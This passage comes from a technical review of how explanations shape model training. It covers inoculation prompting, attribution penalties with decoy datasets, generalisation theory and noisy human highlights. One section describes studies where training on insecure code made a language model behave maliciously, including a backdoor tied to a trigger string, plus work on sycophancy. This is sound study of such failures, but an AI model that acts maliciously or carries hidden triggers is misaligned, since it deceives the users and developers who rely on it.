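In the experiment closest to our film and restaurant example, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. The reviews came with tags for the subjects they mentioned, such as food, service or ambiance. They chose the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance scored lower than the others, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance to predict high scores would do badly.

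The six inoculation instructions tested included "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The results for each condition are averages over at least ten training runs.

| Text added to the prompt | When the model read it | Effect on accuracy with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The best description of the ambiance cue | Training only | Recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue |
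| A description of another subject, such as food or shoe size | Training only | Much less effective than describing the real cue |
| A statement that scores run from 0 to 4 regardless of category | Test only | Made only a small difference |

Even the worst of the six instructions worked substantially better than the statement added only at test time. The more strongly a prompt made the original model rely on ambiance, the less the model tended to rely on it after training. The correlation between this initial reliance and accuracy after training was 0.90. The method also worked with a less obvious cue, a mention of food in prompts without tags.

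The design leaves the model something to learn about sentiment. A mention of ambiance narrows the score to 3 or 4, but the model still needs the rest of the review to choose between them. In our film and restaurant example, topic determines the label completely. An instruction that made the model use topic could leave no errors to correct, and then nothing in training would push the model to learn more about sentiment either.

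### Why a correct explanation could backfire

Training with the instruction to use ambiance made the model use ambiance less once the instruction was removed. Human explanations usually name the feature that people want a model to use. If we attach "the reason is the praise" to every training review, the model might rely on praise when those words are present but learn less about using praise without them.

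The experiment with capitals shows that this can happen to a behaviour. If the developer had wanted capitals, asking for them in the training prompts would have worked against that goal. The case of two confounded features is less clear. If a model already gets the labels right by following the explanation, training puts little pressure on it to learn either feature, so it might keep the preferences it had before training.

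Context distillation would be a safer way to use the same explanation. The teacher sees the explanation, and its answers reflect the praise. The student learns from those answers without seeing the explanation, so it has to learn to use praise on its own. With inoculation, the answers come from a fixed dataset, and the model sees the explanation during training.

### How lasting is the change?

Inoculation does more to make the effect depend on the prompt than to erase what the model has learned. When Wichers and colleagues put an instruction to use ambiance back into the prompt, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did. Across their experiments, two of six models became more likely to follow instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour.

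Tan and colleagues found something similar with models trained to write insecure code. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this. But the prompt "You write insecure code" could still trigger this behaviour at test time, even though it had not appeared in training and called only for insecure code. Good behaviour under a neutral prompt therefore doesn't show that a model will behave well under prompts that resemble the training text.

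The method can also be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Their preliminary tests on two other tasks suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training, perhaps because the model stops interpreting the instruction as it did at first.

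Developers also have to know what to warn against, though they may not need every detail. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular string appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying the string still prevented most of the resulting bad behaviour. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

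## Does penalising attributions change the model or only the attributions?

Penalising a model during training for giving weight to irrelevant features usually improves its attributions, because the penalty acts on them directly, but its predictions may not change. As the tanh(10x₂) example showed, a model can have almost no slope at its training inputs and still base every prediction on the wrong feature. To test whether the penalty changed what the model relies on, researchers have to change the feature at test time and check whether the predictions change too.

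### The loss term by term

The simplified slope penalty from earlier is one part of the loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017. In full, the loss is

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²,

where n is the training example, k the class and d the input feature.

- The first term rewards right answers. It is the ordinary classification loss, in which yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k.
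- The second term rewards right reasons. A person sets Aₙd to 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n, and to 0 otherwise. The term adds up the squared slopes at the places marked 1.
- The third term is weight decay.

Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. A slope of 0.03 on one marked feature then adds 0.9 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 0.4.

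An example that nobody has marked has a row of zeros in A, so the second term is zero for that example. If A contains only ones, the term shrinks every slope and uses no information from the person. Ross and colleagues point out that this can also improve performance on new data, as Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992. Better test accuracy after training with a penalty therefore does not by itself show that the person's marks mattered.

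The loss never pushes up the slopes of relevant features, both because these can be small far from the decision boundary, as mentioned earlier, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. If a review praises a film in every sentence, deleting one "great" should barely change the prediction, so a rule requiring a large slope there would penalise a sensible model.

Programmers normally choose settings like λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same confounded features as the training data, a model that uses the wrong feature may score best. Ross and colleagues instead raise λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value made the first term negligible and reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

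### Decoys in digits and tumours

Ross and colleagues tested the loss by adding decoys to familiar datasets. In the first dataset, a small network had to recognise handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in a random corner, and the square's shade revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random.

For the second, they joined measurements of flowers to measurements of tumours, so that each species of iris always went with one type of tumour. The dataset had only 100 examples, each with four flower measurements and 30 tumour measurements. At test time, they removed the flower measurements.

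| Dataset | Accuracy without the problem | Decoy broken or removed, labels only | Decoy broken or removed, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96% on images without squares | 55% | Matches the result without squares |
| Tumours | 92% with flower measurements present | 81% | Almost the same as with flower measurements present |

The digit test comes close to measuring reliance directly, because it breaks the link between the square's shade and the digit while leaving the digits unchanged. A network that still used the square, but whose attributions no longer showed it, would have done badly. The penalty therefore changed the predictions as well as the attributions.

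A third experiment used tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained only on labels always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the other rule, and at intermediate penalties it used a mixture of the two. They needed to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked examples.

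The evidence for this switch is weaker, because Ross and colleagues identified the network's rule from its slopes, which the penalty itself changes. They did not report a test on images that satisfied one rule and broke the other. When they penalised both rules, accuracy fell to chance, which suggests that the network could not easily keep using a rule after the slopes for that rule had shrunk. But this took a very strong penalty, and they warn that accuracy may be misleading at such strengths.

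The penalty can also be used without any human marks. A program trains one network, marks the features with the largest slopes as irrelevant, trains a second network with those features penalised, and repeats the process. On the digits with decoys, the second network matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, but by the last round some networks had started using the squares again. The procedure doesn't identify which network relies on the right features, so a person still has to choose one, which takes much less work than marking thousands of images.

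### Explanations as limits on the set of models

In the theory of Pukdee and colleagues, an explanation rules out models that violate it. Their main theorem says how much this helps on new data. Take the model with the fewest training errors among those that satisfy the constraint on the explained examples, to within a tolerance τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data is at most

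err(h*) + 2Rₙ + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n).

Here h* is the best model under a slightly stricter constraint, n is the number of labelled examples, and Rₙ measures the flexibility of the models that satisfy a slightly looser constraint. The usual bound, which doesn't use explanations, has almost the same form, but its h* and Rₙ refer to all models. A constraint lowers Rₙ by removing models, and it raises err(h*) if it removes the good ones.

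The saving can be large. Suppose an explanation gives the direction of a linear model's weights to within an angle τ, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Pukdee and colleagues show that the bound on Rₙ then shrinks by a factor of

p sin τ + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√(d/2) sin τ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. For an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the factor is 0.23 with 100 features and 0.10 with 10,000. Since this bound falls with the square root of n, a factor of 0.10 lowers it as much as having 100 times as many labels would. The last term of the theorem doesn't shrink, however. With 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, it is still about 0.09.

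As the number of labels grows, Rₙ approaches zero with or without explanations, so the benefit of explanations disappears. This is reasonable if enough labels would eventually identify the right model. When features are perfectly confounded, no number of labels can do that, so an explanation should be just as useful after a million examples as after a hundred.

The theorem can't account for that benefit, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. If the squares in the test digits still matched the labels, a network that used the squares would do very well and would be a good model by the theorem's standard. Ross and colleagues got their improvement from 55% on test digits from a different source. The earlier argument explains this improvement: the labels are consistent with many ways of dividing weight among the features, and the penalty determines which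 one the network learns.

Pukdee and colleagues also assume that the constraints on different inputs are related, since otherwise it would make no sense to ask whether a model satisfies them on new ones. A rule such as "the slope in x₂ must be zero" applies to every input, but a person who marks the background of one digit hasn't said where the background is in the next. For the digits, they assume that a small neural network could approximate how badly a model violates the constraint on any image. The guarantee then holds, but it may require more marked images.

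In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues trained two-layer networks to copy a known function, with the correct slopes for only 20 inputs. They compared a direct penalty with a method that alternates between finding a teacher and training the network on the labels and the teacher's predictions. The teacher must satisfy the constraint and otherwise agree with the current network on 1,000 unlabelled inputs. On new inputs, this method produced slopes closer to the correct ones than the direct penalty did. They conclude that the direct penalty's effect did not carry over to inputs it had not been applied to, so a good attribution on an explained example may be specific to that example.

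### Would any marks have helped?

A penalty might improve a model without teaching it anything about the marked features. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. Earlier work had trained such models to give more weight to the regions that people considered relevant. Shrestha and colleagues found that training with irrelevant or random regions helped about as much, and concluded that the training worked by preventing overfitting.

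The two-feature model shows how this can happen. Suppose x₂ is easier to learn, so training on labels produces the weights (0.1, 0.9). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, this model predicts −0.8, which is wrong. If we mark one of the two features at random in each example, the penalty falls equally on both weights and moves them to (0.5, 0.5), so the prediction becomes 0. Marking x₂ every time gives (1, 0) and a prediction of 1. A researcher who compared only the correct marks with no marks would credit the explanation with the full improvement of 1.8, but 0.8 of that came from spreading the weight more evenly.

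In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers, including medical ones, to ignore what lay outside a region marked by an expert. The methods could improve accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but the classifiers whose attributions moved closest to the experts' regions did not reliably improve the most. Marking a region also can't exclude a spurious feature inside it, such as the tint on the clothes in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments.

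Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied to the result with random regions in *VisFIS*, and found that human marks could be useful if training combined several objectives:

- The model should answer correctly when it sees only the important regions.
- It should be uncertain when it sees none of them.
- Its answer should stay the same when unimportant regions change.
- Its attributions should agree with the human marks.

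Only the last objective acts on attributions. The other three change the input and train the model on its resulting predictions, so a model that still relies on a feature is penalised when that feature changes, even if its attributions don't show the reliance. Their combined method improved accuracy on ordinary and shifted test data. They also found that predictions were more accurate when the model's explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible.

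### The same highlights as a target and as a prior

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared using the same highlights as a target and as a prior, a comparison that Hartmann and Sonntag cite. People had made the highlights by marking the parts of film reviews that would encourage a reader to see the film or discourage them from seeing it. In the multi-task version, BERT learned to mark those words as well as classify the review. The other version used attention regularisation, the loss on last-layer attention that Kamp and colleagues also tested. Neither version received highlights at test time.

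| Training reviews | Labels only | Highlights as a target | Highlights as a prior on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

The prior was better at every training set size, but its lead over the target fell from 6.3 points to 1.5. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the model needs more examples to learn the extra task of marking words. On question answering, learning to mark words made almost no difference with up to 2,500 examples, while the attention loss raised the F1 score by 2.3 to 3.6 points.

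A more specific loss did still better by using the annotators' record of which phrase in the question referred to the same thing as which phrase in the passage. Training attention to go from one phrase to the other raised the F1 score with 500 examples from 28.9 to 37.3, compared with 31.2 for the attention loss that used only a list of important words. How much of the person's explanation an interpretation function keeps can evidently matter as much as whether the explanation serves as a target or a prior.

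In another experiment, a trained classifier supplied the labels and the highlights. Pruthi and colleagues included a meaningless set of highlights that always marked the first words of a positive review and the next few words of a negative one. These highlights revealed the label but gave no improvement over labels alone, so in this case the content of the highlights did matter.

All these scores come from ordinary test data, and better accuracy may come from the model learning the right words faster rather than dropping a spurious one. Attention is also a weak constraint, because earlier layers mix information between words, so a model can still use a word that gets little attention in the last layer.

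### Training the features instead

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising attributions fails because attributions are unreliable guides to what a model uses, and because the penalty can pull the weights in the opposite direction from the classification loss. Their method avoids attributions and alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on labels. The second blanks out everything except the part of the image that a person marked as the reason for the label, and records the features that the network extracts from what is left. It then trains one added layer to bring the features of the full image close to the recorded ones.

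They tested small networks on telling schematic foxes from cats by head shape, telling whether a triangle points up or down, and telling two similar bird species apart by their beaks. In some training sets, they added a square whose position or colour revealed the label. The test images had no squares.

| Task and number of training images | Squares in training | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
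|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 1,000 | No | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Fox or cat, 1,000 | Yes | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles, 100 | No | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Triangles, 100 | Yes | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Birds, 60 | No | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Birds, 60 | Yes | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The two-step method did best throughout, but much of its lead had nothing to do with the squares. On the birds, the squares barely changed any of the results, so we can't use that comparison to judge which method resists a shortcut. On the triangles, the method led labels alone by about 18 points with or without the squares. Adding squares increased the lead only on the foxes and cats, from 6.6 points to 12.7, and even there the method scored 17.5 points lower with the squares than without them. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that the method can't make a model use only the right reasons.

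Two further tests give better evidence that the explanations changed the rule the networks used. In the first, the researchers removed the bodies of the foxes and cats and left only the heads. With 500 training images, none containing squares, networks trained on labels classified 76.4% of the heads correctly, compared with 89.0% for the two-step method. In the second, they compared ten networks trained on the same 50 images and found that explanations removed much of the disagreement between networks. Those trained on labels agreed with each other on only 56% of test images, close to the 50% expected from coin flips, while those trained with explanations agreed on 93%.

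The gradient penalty did much worse in Tao and Shokri's experiments than in the 2017 decoy experiments. Ross and colleagues marked the decoy itself, whereas Tao and Shokri's annotations mark a small part of the right feature, such as the tip of a fox's head. Tao and Shokri also describe the older methods as matching attributions to the explanation, while the 2017 loss only shrinks gradients. Their result may therefore not apply to the loss as Ross and colleagues used it.

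A fair objection to the decoy experiments is that if we know exactly where the spurious feature is, it is simpler to remove it from the images than to penalise the network for using it. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because human marks can be imprecise, and deleting everything a person marks may remove something useful.

### Concepts instead of whole objects

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, returned to constraining attributions, in vision transformers, which are image models much larger than the networks above. A language model lists parts or surroundings that help to identify each class, such as wings and a long beak for a bird, and an image model finds them in the pictures. No person marks the images, so the explanations are human only in that the models learned them from human data. The attribution method passes the score for the predicted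 class backwards through the network and divides it among the parts of the image.

Training uses three losses. One raises the attributions on the named parts, one lowers them everywhere else, and one keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. The researchers used 1,500 images, three for each of 500 classes. They then left out one loss at a time. The table gives the accuracy of the model ViT-B on ordinary photographs, difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A), drawings and other artworks (ImageNet-R), and rotated objects.

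| Training | Ordinary | Difficult photographs | Artworks | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| All three losses | 82.6% | 24.1% | 36.3% | 46.3% |
| Without lowering attributions elsewhere | 82.5% | 19.1% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Without raising attributions on named parts | 81.3% | 24.1% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| Without keeping predictions stable | 79.8% | 18.0% | 34.3% | 43.1% |

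On difficult photographs, most of the gain comes from lowering attributions outside the named parts, and raising them on those parts adds nothing. This supports Ross and colleagues' choice. Raising attributions on the named parts mattered more for artworks, which often have little background for a model to wrongly rely on.

The last row indicates that a model can learn to produce the right attribution map and still lose much of the benefit of training. Elisha and colleagues report that without the third loss, the attributions closely matched the objects' outlines but accuracy dropped severely. In their table, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 1.7 points, but most of the gain on difficult ones disappeared.

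The full method seems to have changed the models' predictions beyond the classes used in fine-tuning. On difficult photographs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points for those classes and 8.0 points for the others, so the models had not just memorised where to look for each class. However, general smoothing could have the same effect, and a comparison with randomly placed masks would help to rule it out. Ordinary object outlines raised ViT-B's accuracy on difficult photographs to 24.1%, compared with 26.1% for named parts in the same table. But the paper's other table gives 24.1% for named parts, so their 2-point advantage is no larger than the discrepancy between the two tables.

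The researchers also compared their method with older ones on rotated objects. Two that constrained attributions, including that of Ross and colleagues, raised ViT-B's accuracy from 40.3% to between 42% and 45%. A method that used explanations to alter the training images reached 50.7%, close to the new method's 52.2%. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found larger gains in accuracy from altering images.

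Another approach constrains the model's internal activations during training. In concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), researchers identify directions in a language model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions. They stop removing it once fine-tuning ends, and they report that the model then shows less of the unwanted behaviour, without changing the training data.

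Removing x₂ from our two-feature model during training shows why this might work. The model then computes only w₁x₁, so w₁ rises to 1 and w₂ receives no updates. If w₂ started at 0, the finished model relies on x₁ alone. If w₂ started at 0.5, it is still 0.5 when we restore x₂, and the model computes x₁ + 0.5x₂. The method can therefore stop a model from learning to use a feature, but it doesn't remove existing reliance. It also requires finding every direction that carries x₂, since the model could learn to use any we miss.

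### When the marks are incomplete or wrong

A highlight can leave out words that matter or include words that don't. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) measured the effect of both mistakes on BERT. One task was to judge whether an answer to a question about a passage was correct. A classifier trained on full passages got 68% right. When given only the sentences that people had marked, it got 74% right, so leaving out the unmarked sentences removed some distracting text.

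The researchers then randomly removed words from the marks or added irrelevant ones. The advantage disappeared once about 40% of the marked words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On e-SNLI and FEVER, a set of factual claims, the marks were useful only when more than 90% of the marked words remained.

Even unaltered human highlights can mislead a model. When the classifier saw only the highlighted text, it gave the wrong answer for 26% of the passages. It would have got 27% of those right from the full text. For example, FEVER includes the false claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not highlight the statement that the company has belonged to Wanda Group since 2016, which makes the error harder to spot.

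These experiments hid words from the classifier instead of penalising slopes, but a penalty should show a similar asymmetry. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₃, where the two features vary independently, and a person marks only x₁ as relevant. A penalty λw₃² then reduces the weight on x₃ from 1 to

w₃ = 1/(1 + λ),

which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 9. More data won't correct this if the penalty grows along with the data. If the person also marks x₄, which has nothing to do with the label, the only result is that no penalty applies to it, and with enough labels its weight goes to zero anyway. The exception is a spurious x₄ that always equals x₁. Marking it as relevant leaves the labels unable to separate the two, just as they were before anyone gave an explanation.

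A weak penalty limits the harm from wrong marks. With λ = 0.01, the missed feature x₃ keeps 99% of its weight because the labels are strong evidence that it matters. This protection only covers mistakes that the labels can expose. When two features are perfectly confounded, even a weak penalty can enforce a wrong mark as easily as a right one, as in the earlier derivation.

Pruthi and colleagues found that missing marks also lower the model's accuracy when the highlights guide attention. They removed marks at random in steps of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between the amount removed and accuracy was −0.72.

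Carton and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for faulty human marks. They started with a model trained to select the words that humans had marked and then predict from its selection. They penalised missing a marked word more than adding an unmarked one, and gave the predictor the whole text with the selected words tagged as important. The best combination raised accuracy on the passages from 68.1% to 71.2%, compared with 67.0% for the standard way of training on marks. The gains over ordinary BERT were 1.3 points on FEVER and a non-significant 0.4 on e-SNLI. But a predictor given the whole text is not guaranteed to rely on the selected words.

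They also tried training only on marks from which the model could predict the right label. This made no clear difference on the passages and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, perhaps because the model had fewer marks to learn from.
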